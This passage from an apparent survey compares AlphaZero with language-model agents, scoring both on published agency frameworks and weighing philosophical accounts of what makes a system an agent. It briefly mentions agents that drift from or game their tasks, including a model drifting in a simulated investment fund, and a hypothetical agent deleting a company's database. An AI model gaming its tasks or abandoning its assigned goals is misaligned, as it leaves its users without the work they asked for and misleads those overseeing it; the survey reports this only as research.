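| Gemma-3-27B writing couplets | Not tested | Probes and interventions |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B writing couplets | Not tested | Probes only, at the end of the first line |

The evidence that plans guide actions is therefore stronger for game agents, perhaps partly because their networks are easier to study. Leela's network and the Sokoban agent have activations for each square, so researchers could guess where to look for a plan. GPT-OSS-20B also has activations for each cell of the grid, but Arghal and colleagues trained their probes on the end of the prompt, where no activation belongs to a particular cell. They cite findings that a probe can often read a fact from a single layer, while changing the behaviour takes wider edits.

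None of these studies found a representation of winning. Jenner and colleagues' results show that the chess network uses future moves to choose its next one, but not why it favours those moves. Researchers can easily show that a language-model agent's instructed goal affects its behaviour by changing the prompt, but tracing how the instruction leads to an action is much harder. If a reasoning model writes down its plan, researchers can test the plan's influence by editing the text instead of the activations.

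## Scores on published dimensions of agency

AI governance researchers have to compare systems as different as a Go program and a self-driving car, usually without access to the systems' neural networks. They therefore use public information about what each system can do to rate it on several dimensions of agenticness. The ranking of AlphaZero relative to language-model agents depends on the framework, and some published scores do not follow from the frameworks' own definitions.

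### The scales of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel turned each of their four properties into a scale from 0 to 5. Three of the scales are:

| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as directed | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued fairly directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with a person ready to take over | One goal that takes a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks, such as board games |
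| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs input on critical decisions | Several subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several domains that need different abilities |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most domains of human thought |
| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

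Efficacy depends on how much an agent affects its environment and on whether that environment is simulated, mediated or physical. A simulated environment, such as a game, is self-contained, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment, the agent affects the outside world only through people who act on its output. In a physical environment, the agent affects objects directly.

| Environment | Only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
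|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Apart from the first column of scores, each step down or to the right raises the score by one level. A small impact on the physical world therefore gets the same score as complete control of a simulated one.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel scored four systems:

| Dimension | AlphaGo | ChatGPT-3.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | Waymo's self-driving car |
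|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A.3 | A.2 | A.3 | A.4 |
| Efficacy | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Goal complexity | GC.2 | GC.3 | GC.4 | GC.4 |
| Generality | G.1 | G.3 | G.3 | G.2 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores the same as AlphaGo on autonomy and higher on every other dimension. Even ChatGPT-3.5, which could only write replies in a chat, scores higher than AlphaGo on every dimension except autonomy.

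### Testing AlphaGo's scores

AlphaGo's efficacy score is the most doubtful. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave it E.1 because it can affect only the results of games and cannot change the rules. But they rated a Waymo car E.4, even though it cannot change the laws of physics. A better reason for E.1 is that AlphaGo has a limited set of actions, which is one of their criteria for constrained impact. However, they also describe an agent's capability within an environment as its level of control over outcomes, and they credit AlphaGo with complete mastery of its domain. By that description, AlphaGo has comprehensive control of a simulated world, which is E.3 in their matrix. The two criteria lead to different scores for a system that has few kinds of action and nearly always gets the result it aims for.

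A thermostat also has a limited set of actions, but it acts on the physical world, so the matrix puts it at E.3, two levels above AlphaGo. This ranking makes some sense as a rough guide to risk, because a faulty thermostat can let pipes freeze while a lost game of Go harms nobody, but it does not measure how effectively AlphaGo pursues its goal. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed the matrix as a guide to risk, call it a heuristic and accept that its weights may need adjusting.

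One suggestion is that researchers could measure impact more precisely by an agent's empowerment, which is its capacity to influence what it will observe later. Empowerment depends on the actions available, not on how well the agent chooses among them. A player that picks legal moves at random has the same options as AlphaGo in any position, so it has the same empowerment.

The matrix also has no obvious row for an agent that acts directly on real computer systems. If an agent deletes a company's database, nobody else carries out the action, so the environment isn't mediated, but the agent hasn't handled a physical object either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet E.3 because it acted mainly through people and had some direct effects through software. An agent that works mostly through software seems closer to the physical row, since its effects are real and may be irreversible.

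AlphaGo meets the definition of GC.2 because it has a single goal that takes a long sequence of moves. The scale rises with the number and difficulty of an agent's subgoals, regardless of how firmly the agent pursues them. An agent that can organise a conference, balancing the venue, the speakers and the budget, could therefore earn GC.4 even if it dropped the task whenever someone emailed it about something else, while AlphaGo, which nothing distracts, would stay at GC.2.

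GC.2 may be too low even as a measure of complexity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention measuring a goal's complexity by the length of its shortest description, under which "win at Go" is simple, or by the computation needed to achieve it. They associate GC.3 and GC.4 with NP, a class of problems whose solutions are easy to check but may be very hard to find. Working out who wins at chess, generalised to boards of any size, is at least as hard as any problem in NP. They also give superhuman play at Go and StarCraft as examples of what greater goal complexity makes possible, which fits poorly with a score of 2 out of 5.

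AlphaGo scores A.3 on autonomy because people start and end its games, handle technical problems and make sure it follows tournament procedure. None of this is part of choosing moves, and a Waymo car also needs a passenger to tell it where to go. During a game, AlphaGo fits the definition of A.4, since it does everything alone in certain circumstances. Claude 3.5 Sonnet equals or beats AlphaGo on all four dimensions in the published scores, but this depends on two questionable scores for AlphaGo. If we change those to A.4 and E.3, AlphaGo leads Claude on autonomy, matches it on efficacy and trails on the other two.

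The generality score is sound because each trained AlphaZero network plays only one board game, though the training method mastered three and so appears to meet G.2.

### Autonomy and the user's role

*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) reports an argument by Feng and colleagues that autonomy is separate from capability, because a designer can decide how much a capable agent involves its user. Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. AlphaZero is at level 5 during a game, because people can only watch.

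A language-model agent can operate at several levels on this scale. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used products. They placed ChatGPT Agent at levels 2 to 4, partly because it needs approval for sensitive steps such as paying, and the browser agent Perplexity Comet at levels 4 to 5. With HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, the user works at levels 1 to 3 while designing an agent, but the finished agent can run at level 5, triggered by events such as a change in a database. According to *How are AI agents used?* (2026), an agent's autonomy depends on how someone has configured it rather than on which tools it has.

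On Mirsky's autonomy scale, an agent at level 2 out of 5 carries out well-defined subtasks alone, while one at level 3 also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places a group of language-model agents at level 2 because they sent emails, ran commands and managed files, but could not reliably tell when to defer to their owners. AlphaZero cannot hand a difficult position to a person, so it would also be at level 2 at most. An agent that never asks for help can therefore have the highest score on Feng and colleagues' scale and a low one on Mirsky's.

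### A definition that favours AlphaZero

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- Underspecification: how far the system can achieve a goal without being told how.
- Directness of impact: how far its actions affect the world without a person in between.
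- Goal-directedness: how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective.
- Long-term planning: how far its designers built or trained it to make decisions that depend on one another over time, or to predict far ahead.

AlphaZero scores very high on goal-directedness in this sense. Its objective is a number, the expected result of the game, and its moves are what we would expect from a system trained to increase that number. A language-model agent also acts this way when it works on code that has to pass a set of tests. But its objective changes with every prompt, and many instructions, such as "make this letter friendlier", don't specify a quantity.

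The definition is useful only if it names an objective. A language model with only pretraining acts very much as if trained to predict text, which is a quantifiable objective, so it would score high too. If the objective is winning at chess, AlphaZero clearly scores higher.

The language-model agent scores higher than AlphaZero on directness of impact, because it can act outside a game. *How are AI agents used?* gives the example of investment, where a chatbot can only describe a strategy but an agent can make the trades. Chan and colleagues describe factory robots that work for long periods without an operator as autonomous but lacking agency, because they work only within the factory and affect only the product. AlphaZero is similarly limited, since its moves affect only the game.

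The other two characteristics do not clearly separate the two kinds of agent. AlphaZero receives no advice about strategy, whereas Stockfish 8 uses hand-written features. A language-model agent can also work from a one-sentence instruction, though its user or scaffold may add detailed directions. AlphaZero evaluates each move by how the whole game is likely to end, but it keeps no written plan from one move to the next. Language-model agents can keep plans and notes over runs of several hours.

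### Shavit and colleagues' four components

*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, rates a system as more agentic the better it achieves difficult goals (goal complexity) in complicated environments (environmental complexity), adapts to changes (adaptability) and works without close supervision (independent execution). The paper doesn't score AlphaZero, but it describes Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov, as an earlier kind of agentic system.

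Shavit and colleagues divide goal complexity into two parts, and AlphaZero scores high on one and low on the other. The first is how hard the goal would be for a person to achieve, and no person can beat the best chess programs. The second is how wide a range of goals the system can achieve, and AlphaZero can achieve only one. To illustrate environmental complexity, Shavit and colleagues rate a system that plays any board game expertly above one that plays only chess. AlphaZero is near the bottom on that component.

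Adaptability means coping with novel or unexpected circumstances. AlphaZero can handle positions it has never encountered, but it would need retraining to adapt fully to a new rule for winning. Language-model agents can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. AlphaZero scores higher on independent execution, which means achieving goals reliably with little human help. A language-model agent may also work without help, but it is more likely to produce output in the wrong format, lose track of its task or stop early.

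### Kapoor and colleagues' three clusters

Kapoor and colleagues group the features that make a system more agentic into three clusters. The language-model agent leads in all of them:

- Environment and goals: a wide range of tasks, long time horizons, unexpected changes, and complex goals that come without directions.
- User interface and supervision: instructions in ordinary language and little need for supervision.
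- System design: tools, planning, and a language model that decides what the program does next.

Part of this lead comes from the choice of dimensions, because Kapoor and colleagues were describing what people mean by "agent" when they talk about language-model systems. AlphaZero can't earn credit for letting a language model decide what happens next. That feature earns credit because it makes the program's course dynamic, but AlphaZero's network also directs its search to different branches in every position. AlphaZero also needs no supervision during a game, but it can't take instructions in ordinary language, so it gets no credit for that.

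### Both agents on all four frameworks

The table scores an agent like AlphaZero and a capable language-model agent of late 2026 whose scaffold gives it a command line and a browser. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel published the scores in brackets for AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The other scores are unpublished judgements based on each framework's definitions, and the table gives a reason for each.

| Dimension | AlphaZero-class agent | Language-model agent |
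|---|---|---|
| **Kasirzadeh and Gabriel** | | |
| Autonomy | A.4: plays whole games alone (AlphaGo: A.3) | A.4: can work alone for hours (Claude: A.3) |
| Efficacy | E.3: controls nearly every result in a simulated world (AlphaGo: E.1) | E.4: makes lasting changes to real computer systems (Claude: E.3) |
| Goal complexity | GC.2: one goal, long sequences of moves (AlphaGo: GC.2) | GC.4: balances many subgoals, within tasks that people set (Claude: GC.4) |
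| Generality | G.1: one game per trained network (AlphaGo: G.1) | G.4: works in most domains, including mathematics, programming and writing (Claude: G.3) |
| **Chan and colleagues** | | |
| Underspecification | High: receives no advice on strategy | High: can work from one sentence |
| Directness of impact | Low: affects nothing outside the game | High: sends emails and edits files itself |
| Goal-directedness | High: chooses moves by expected result | Medium: usually pursues its instructions, but may drift or game the task |
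| Long-term planning | High: judges moves by how the game will end | High: keeps plans and notes over long runs |
| **Shavit and colleagues** | | |
| Goal complexity | Medium: superhuman, but at one goal | High: many goals, including open problems in mathematics |
| Environmental complexity | Low: one board game | High: many domains and tools |
| Adaptability | Low: needs retraining for a new goal | High: learns unfamiliar games as it plays |
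| Independent execution | High: needs no help during a game | Medium: often needs no help, but is less reliable |
| **Kapoor and colleagues** | | |
| Environment and goals | Low: fixed rules and one goal | High: varied tasks, often without directions |
| User interface and supervision | Medium: needs no supervision, but takes no instructions | High: takes ordinary instructions and needs little supervision |
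| System design | Medium: plans by search, but has no tools | High: plans, uses tools and decides its next step |

The language-model agent scores higher in ten rows and AlphaZero in two, with three ties. The most debatable scores are AlphaZero's for E.3, for the reasons above, and the language-model agent's "medium" for goal-directedness. The language-model agent's pursuit of a goal varies so much with the model, the prompt and the scaffold that one level can't describe it well. For example, GPT-5.1 showed practically no drift in the simulated investment fund, while GPT-4o mini drifted badly.

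### Frameworks that reward or penalise a fixed goal

Other frameworks give more weight to how firmly an agent holds its goal. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions intended to be independent of intelligence. Preference rigidity is how consistent a system's preferences are across tasks, and independent operation is how far it can proceed without human oversight. Goal persistence is how well it adapts its strategy to keep pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles. AlphaZero would score high on all three within its game. A language-model agent would probably score lower on preference rigidity, because a new prompt can reverse what it tries to do.

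Lassiter and Bent also describe a test with five scales from 0 to 4, for which Chiappetta and Mahari drew on American case law and philosophical writing about intent. The top level of foresight requires reliably forecasting many branches of what might happen, which is a fair description of AlphaZero's tree search. The top level of temporal commitment requires a system to maintain its plans under adversarial pressure. AlphaZero keeps trying to win whatever its opponent does, so it would score 4 there too. It would score near the bottom for volition, which measures initiative, whereas a language-model agent that launches its own multi-step plans would score 3.

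A fixed goal can also count against a system. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) sets three minimum requirements for agency: a measurable and lasting effect on the environment, goal-directed behaviour, and awareness of the environment's state that persists between interactions. To count as goal-directed, a system must have goals that adapt to the environment "rather than having fixed optimization targets". Read literally, this disqualifies AlphaZero because its goal is fixed, the same property that gives it a high score for goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' framework.

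Bent applies the requirement less strictly. Bent's examples of basic goal-directed behaviour include a stock-control system that keeps its core goal and changes only its approach, and a vacuum-cleaning robot with a single objective. AlphaZero changes its approach after every move its opponent makes, so it should qualify if these systems do.

### Why a total would mislead

*Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) rates systems from 0 to 3 on eight dimensions, divided into two groups of four, and adds the scores within each group. A total of 6 in a group counts as high agency. One group, environmental agency, covers perception, interactivity, mode of operation and use of context.

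Because the scores are added together, a high score on one dimension can make up for a zero on another. A program that monitors security cameras could earn 2 for combining sound and pictures, 2 for running continuously and 2 for remembering past events. Its total of 6 would count as high environmental agency, even if it scored 0 for interactivity because it never acts on its environment.

Wissuchek and Zschech's other group, cognitive agency, covers knowledge, reasoning, self-improvement and attention to norms. They give Microsoft's Copilot Chat 4 points in this group, although they rate its reasoning at 0 because it answers in one step. AlphaZero would score 1 point for searching through sequences of actions and nothing for the rest, since its knowledge is narrow, its weights are fixed during play and it takes no account of social norms. These totals are a poor measure of which system reasons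 its way to a goal.

Adding levels also assumes that all the steps are the same size, although the levels only put systems in order. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, AlphaGo's published scores add up to 7 and ChatGPT-3.5's to 10. Renumbering autonomy levels 3, 4 and 5 as 7, 8 and 9 keeps the systems in the same order on autonomy, but raises AlphaGo's total to 11, above ChatGPT-3.5's. The definitions don't make either numbering more correct. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid the problem by presenting each system's scores as a profile, without a total.

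Combining the frameworks also counts generality more than once. It is a separate dimension for Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and it is part of Shavit and colleagues' goal complexity and environmental complexity and of Kapoor and colleagues' environment and goals. Four of the language-model agent's ten leads in the table therefore come at least partly from the range of things it can do. Shavit and colleagues hold that agenticness is distinct from generality. An agent that can pursue many goals may pursue each of them weakly, so generality should count as only one dimension.

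If a system must meet a minimum on every dimension, a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Staufer and colleagues use this rule to decide which products belong in their index. A system needs at least intermediate autonomy, the ability to make three or more tool calls on its own in pursuit of a high-level goal, the ability to change things directly on a computer, and enough generality to adapt to new tasks. AlphaZero fails on generality, no matter how well it plays. Excluding it is reasonable for an index of general-purpose products, but passing or failing doesn't show how strongly a system pursues a goal.

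### Rankings that survive a change of framework

The language-model agent of late 2026 scores at least as high as AlphaZero on every one of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales, even after we raise AlphaZero's scores for autonomy and efficacy. This is the most secure kind of ranking, because it holds however we weight the dimensions or renumber their levels. The language-model agent also leads in all three of Kapoor and colleagues' clusters. AlphaZero leads on goal-directedness in Chan and colleagues' framework and on independent execution in Shavit and colleagues', so the language-model agent's advantage doesn't extend to every dimension of those two frameworks.

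Rankings on particular properties are more consistent across frameworks. The language-model agent ranks higher in frameworks that give credit for a wide range of tasks or effects outside a game. AlphaZero ranks higher in those that give credit for keeping one fixed objective, although under Bent's minimum requirements this could count against it. Which agent ranks higher on autonomy depends on whether autonomy means needing no help, involving the user little or knowing when to ask for help.

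The language-model agent's lead also depends on its scaffold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a system's profile can change greatly with its tools and the way people deploy it. If we move the same language model from a command line to a scaffold with only three chess actions, it can no longer directly affect the outside world, and most of its generality goes unused. Its efficacy can then be no higher than AlphaZero's. The main remaining differences are how well each plays and how consistently it tries to win, and AlphaZero is ahead on both.

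## Philosophical arguments about which kind is an agent

Governance researchers use scales that treat agency as a matter of degree, so both kinds of system count as having some. Philosophers also ask what a system needs to be an agent at all. AlphaZero qualifies under some of their definitions and a language model that has only learned to predict text does not, while neither qualifies under other definitions.

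### Learning what actions lead to

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) starts from Fred Dretske's theory that agency requires a certain kind of learning, but argues that the theory sets too low a standard. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a particular state whenever the bird sees red pellets, and the bird learns to peck when its visual system is in that state. Under Dretske's theory, this pecking is an action. Butlin's counterexample is AlexNet, an image-labelling program from 2012. It meets the standard because it learned to answer "panda" when its network is in a state that goes with pictures of pandas, but it pursues no goal.

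What AlexNet lacks is sensitivity to instrumental value, which is the value an output has because of what it makes possible later. AlexNet learned by supervised learning. Each training picture came with the correct label, and AlexNet's answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, the feedback is a reward instead of a correct answer, and each action affects the situations that follow. One common method, Q-learning, adjusts the estimated value Q(s, a) of an action in the direction of

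R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is the discount factor and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next state. Suppose a learner values a queen sacrifice at 0.1, plays it, and reaches a position where it values the best move at 0.8. With no immediate reward and no discount, the result is 0 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so its estimate for the sacrifice goes up. Over many games, credit for a win passes back to the moves that made it possible.

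We can set out Butlin's argument like this:

1. A system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce outputs because they help it do well over a series of interactions with its environment.
2. Reinforcement learning can teach this, because it responds to how outputs affect later inputs and rewards.
3. Supervised learning cannot teach it, because it only compares each output with the correct one.
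4. Therefore, systems that learned by reinforcement are agents, and systems that learned only by supervision are not.

On Butlin's account, agency depends on a system's history. Ruoss and colleagues' chess network learned from Stockfish's evaluations and never played a game during training. Butlin would not call it an agent, even if it made the same moves as a network trained by reinforcement learning. He also accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent.

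Butlin cares about a system's history because it determines what counts as a mistake. Many philosophers of biology hold that a body part's function is whatever natural selection preserved it for doing. Learning can set a standard in a similar way. If Stockfish misjudges a position and picks a losing move, a network trained to copy Stockfish meets the standard set by its training when it plays that move, but a network that learned from wins and losses fails by its own standard when it does the same. This difference affects how we explain and evaluate the move, but it doesn't help us predict it.

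### AlphaZero, AlphaStar and reward-trained language models

AlphaZero should qualify as an agent on Butlin's account, because its training as a whole depends on what its moves lead to. Its network learns by matching targets, much as AlexNet did, but those targets come from its own games and searches. Butlin accepts a simpler method, Monte Carlo control, on similar grounds. That method averages the total reward that followed each action, without representing which states the action led to. AlphaZero's training matters because its programmers supplied the rules it searches with, and Butlin holds that planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency, since it involves no learning. AlphaZero stops learning once its training ends, but Butlin counts such a system as an agent because its past learning still explains its moves.

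On this account, AlphaStar became an agent partway through its training. Imitation alone made it a good player but not yet an agent. It gradually became one as learning from reward came to explain more of what it did.

A language model with only pretraining does not qualify as an agent, because during pretraining its guess at the next word does not affect the text that follows. Butlin notes that this can be hard to see when people use the model, because a model that writes a long passage receives its own earlier words as input. The model has never learned to exploit its effect on that input.

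Butlin mentions models with further reinforcement learning but does not separately judge whether they are agents, and the answer depends on what counts as one output. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, presents reinforcement learning as the basis of agency in artificial systems. His example is a puzzle in which Julia has two sisters and one brother, and the solver must find how many sisters her brother has. The solution first works out that there are three girls in total. If each word is an output, that step receives no reward by itself but makes the right answer more likely, so rewarding right answers teaches a model to write such steps for their instrumental value.

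If the whole reply is one output, the episode ends after one reply and one reward. This resembles a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among slot machines with different payouts. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the situation they face next.

Language-model agents that learn from whole runs of tool use avoid this ambiguity. When such an agent edits a program and runs the tests, its actions change what it reads next, and its reward depends on how the run ends. It therefore meets Butlin's conditions, at least for the outputs that reward training explains. Pretraining still explains many of its other outputs, so the system may be an agent in some of what it does and an imitator in the rest.

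### Acting for reasons

Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, makes a stronger claim about systems that search forward with a model of their environment. Their form of agency, Butlin argues, may reasonably be called action for reasons. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, summarises the argument, which comes to this:

1. A system acts for reasons if it represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on the basis of those facts.
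2. If an action leads to a valuable outcome, that fact counts in its favour.
3. A system that searches forward represents where its actions lead and how valuable the results are, and it uses this information to choose.
4. Therefore, such a system acts for reasons.

AlphaZero fits this description well. If it does not capture a pawn because its search found that the capture would lose a rook four moves later, it has represented the consequence and acted on it. MuZero is an even clearer case because it also learned the model it searches with. AlphaStar has no search program, so the argument applies to it only if its network looks ahead internally, as the Sokoban agents' networks do.

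A reward-trained language model can write out what several moves would lead to and then pick one. The argument applies if the written comparison influences the choice, and whether it does will vary between models and tasks. Chen and Chen's models, for instance, did not choose better after predicting the results of their actions.

Dung thinks the argument sets too low a standard for acting for reasons. The human brain also calculates the outcomes of possible movements, but a person cannot reflect on those calculations, and many philosophers would not call them the person's reasons. Dung suggests that acting for reasons may require having beliefs and being able to consider one's reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them. AlphaZero can replace one value estimate with a better one, but it cannot consider whether winning is a good reason to give up a rook. A language model can at least write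 an assessment of whether a reason is good, though the text alone doesn't show that the assessment affects what the model does.

### Sutton and Patel on predicting text

Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for work on reinforcement learning, argues that language models have no real goal. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton says that having a goal is the essence of intelligence. When Patel suggests that language models have the goal of predicting the next token, Sutton answers that this is "not a substantive goal" because it does not change the world. In his view, a system that predicts the tokens it receives has no influence on them.

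Sutton also argues that a goal lets a system learn by checking what it knows against what happens, because the goal makes some actions right and others wrong. He thinks a language model in conversation has no such check, because it may say what it expects a user to reply but does not adjust when the reply is unexpected.

Patel granted that predicting tokens is not a goal about the external world, but argued that a model does respond to surprises within a conversation, since it can notice that its approach to a mathematics problem is wrong and start again. He also argued that imitation gives a model a reasonable starting point, from which it can get some answers right and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that starting from human knowledge need not be harmful in principle, but said that in practice researchers become locked into it and lose to those whose methods learn from experience.

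Patel's strongest example was a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that such systems can have the goal of finding a proof and are "in some way given that goal". But he distinguished mathematics, where a system can compute the consequences of a step, from the physical world, where it has to learn them.

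Sutton's argument holds for pretraining but not for agents trained on outcomes, because their actions change the world they work in. What a network learned to predict doesn't determine what it aims at after further training. If rewarding correct proofs can give a system a goal, so can rewarding working programs. The contrast between mathematics and the physical world is about how a system learns the effects of its actions, and a system can have a goal before it knows how to reach it.

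Requiring continual learning would also rule out AlphaZero, which has the goal of winning even though its weights stay fixed while it plays. A language-model agent's weights are likewise fixed while it works, but it can still adjust to surprises within a task. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, for example, language-model agents drop a hypothesis about the rules when the result of an action contradicts it. They usually lose what they learn this way when they lose their notes, which may limit what they can achieve. Byrnes's argument about imitation also concerns the limits of a system's abilities, and a system with limited abilities can still have a goal.

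Patel and Sutton may disagree partly because they are thinking of different examples of intelligence. One commenter in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* thought Patel had science and engineering in mind, while Sutton was thinking of human infants.

### Could AlphaZero come to want something else?

Jebari and Lundborg (2020), in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, accept that AlphaZero is an agent but deny that it could become a general agent, able to act in many kinds of situation. They define a desire for an outcome as a disposition to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. They call a desire productive to the extent that it can direct behaviour in diverse situations. A rabbit's desire to satisfy its hunger is productive because, when the rabbit notices some salad, that desire leads to a new desire to eat the salad.

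AlphaZero's desire, they say, is only to arrange the pieces on a digital board into a winning position. If it wanted to win chess matches and knew enough about the world, it would try to persuade people to play against it. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A general agent needs productive desires.
2. A system can acquire new desires only from desires it already has or through an outside influence, such as a programmer or natural selection.
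3. Unproductive desires cannot give rise to more productive ones.
4. AlphaZero has only unproductive desires.
5. Therefore, AlphaZero cannot become a general agent by improving itself.

Jebari and Lundborg defend the second step by contrasting desires with beliefs. Looking out of the window can correct a belief that it is raining, but it cannot by itself make anyone want rain. For the third step, they argue that wanting a winning position can lead AlphaZero to want to move a pawn from d2 to d3, but wanting to move that pawn could never lead it to want a winning position.

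The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this leaves no explanation of how a system gets its first desire. A network that will learn StarCraft starts with random weights and no desire to win. The optimiser, the program that adjusts the weights during training, then gives it one. Ngo thinks it is arbitrary whether we count the optimiser as part of the agent or as an outside influence. If we count it as part of the agent, the agent has acquired a desire without deriving it from an earlier one. In a complex enough environment, the same process might produce a general agent.

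Ngo also thinks Jebari and Lundborg's notion of desire is too permissive. They write that a thermostat desires to switch on the air conditioning when its thermometer reaches a certain reading. Ngo objects that by this standard we could ascribe desires to rocks, and would rather say that the thermostat was designed to do this and has no desires. Ngo thinks this part of the dispute is mostly semantic.

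Jebari and Lundborg are probably right that more self-play would not give AlphaZero wider goals. The simplest explanation, which requires no theory of desire, is that everything AlphaZero observes, does and earns reward for concerns a board game. For a person, chess is just one of the situations in a single life. Patel raised a related worry with Sutton, that MuZero had to be trained separately for each game. Sutton replied that its designers had not been trying to build one agent for all the games, and that the method does not require separate training.

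Language models are a harder case for the argument. Training on the narrow task of predicting text produced networks that can take on aims in many domains after some further training. Jebari and Lundborg could answer that the outside influence came from human writing and the developers. That answer would save their second step, but the argument would then give little assurance about ordinary training, which always involves such influences. They also describe a scenario in which researchers create a general agent without realising it, which they think is unlikely but do not argue against in detail.

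A language-model agent's goals can be productive, in the sense that they can direct a wide range of behaviour. For example, an agent that has access to a command line and is prompted to win a chess game may aim to find a chess engine, install it and learn its commands. An agent may still abandon a productive goal easily, though.

### Dung's five dimensions

Dung rates agency on five dimensions, two of them from Chan and colleagues, instead of choosing between definitions. On this account, any agency requires at least minimal goal-directedness. Dung's examples include chess engines, game-playing reinforcement learners and chatbots. The table extends the definitions to AlphaZero and to a 2026 language-model agent with tools and some training on outcomes.

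| Dimension | What it requires | AlphaZero | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Keeps seeking certain states; at a high level, chooses by comparing the value of outcomes | High, because its search compares outcomes | At least minimal, and higher when it compares outcomes before acting |
| Autonomy | Acts without being set off by someone; at a high level, relies on learning | Acts alone within a game and learned how to play | Usually needs a first prompt, then can work for hours; learned nearly all it knows |
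| Efficacy | Affects the world without a person in between | Low, because its world is virtual | Higher, because it changes real computer systems |
| Planning | Has learned instrumental value; at a high level, plans far ahead | Looks ahead within one game | Can plan over long and varied tasks, less reliably |
| Intentionality | Has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons | No sign of reflection | Can write about its reasons; whether it truly reflects is disputed |

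Dung holds that one system has more agency overall than another only if it at least equals the other on every dimension and exceeds it on at least one. AlphaZero is ahead on goal-directedness and the language-model agent is ahead on efficacy, so neither has more agency overall.

The difference in autonomy is smaller than Dung's examples suggest. Dung writes that ChatGPT starts acting only when prompted, whereas video-game agents act continuously without prompts. But someone has to start a game for AlphaZero, and a scaffold can start a language-model agent whenever a new email arrives.

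Dung's higher level of goal-directedness comes from psychology, which contrasts it with habit. A habitual system has learned which actions tend to work, but does not represent the outcomes that make them worthwhile. Psychologists test for the difference with outcome devaluation, for example by teaching a rat to press a lever for food and then making the food unattractive. A rat that immediately presses less was pressing to get the food, while one that keeps pressing as before was acting from habit.

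The imagined rule change that made checkmate a loss would be a similar test. AlphaZero's search would partly pass it, but its policy network alone would fail. A language model that reads about the change might do better on this test than AlphaZero, though it plays chess much worse.

Shea (2026), in *Representation and Agency*, proposes that a system is more of an agent if it has better mechanisms for keeping its representations consistent and its behaviour unified in purpose. Accounts of AI agency have largely overlooked this further dimension. AlphaZero's design provides much of this unity, because one network estimates the value of every position. A language-model agent has to reconcile its instructions, its trained dispositions and whatever it reads while working, and the investment-fund experiments show that it sometimes fails to do so.

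### Accounts that set a threshold

In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) argue that treating agency as a matter of degree leaves out something important. People keep fail-safes around a machine that merely resembles an agent but might trust a real agent with responsibility, so they need to know which they are dealing with. On their account, an agent's accessible history, its repertoire of possible actions and its environment always influence what it does, and its actions change all three in turn. An agent can also develop new goals while pursuing the ones it started with. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack food open with a stone may then start cracking open other kinds of objects.

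Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language-model agents of 2024 fell short of genuine agency, because their developers had prepared them for particular tasks and it made no difference which copy did the work. The characters in a 2023 experiment by Park and colleagues came closest. The experiment used ChatGPT to run the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville. Each character began with a paragraph about its identity, then accumulated memories that shaped its later plans. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think there is a case that these characters were genuine agents inside the simulation, though the characters sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or made up events. Park and colleagues said that the behaviour did not imply genuine agency.

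AlphaZero would not qualify as an agent either. It carries no memory from one game to the next, so two copies with the same weights are interchangeable, and it cannot form a goal outside its game. A language-model agent of 2026 that keeps notes over a long task comes closer. Its earlier work affects what it does next, and it may decide to build a simulator without being asked. But its individual history ends with the task if the scaffold deletes the notes.

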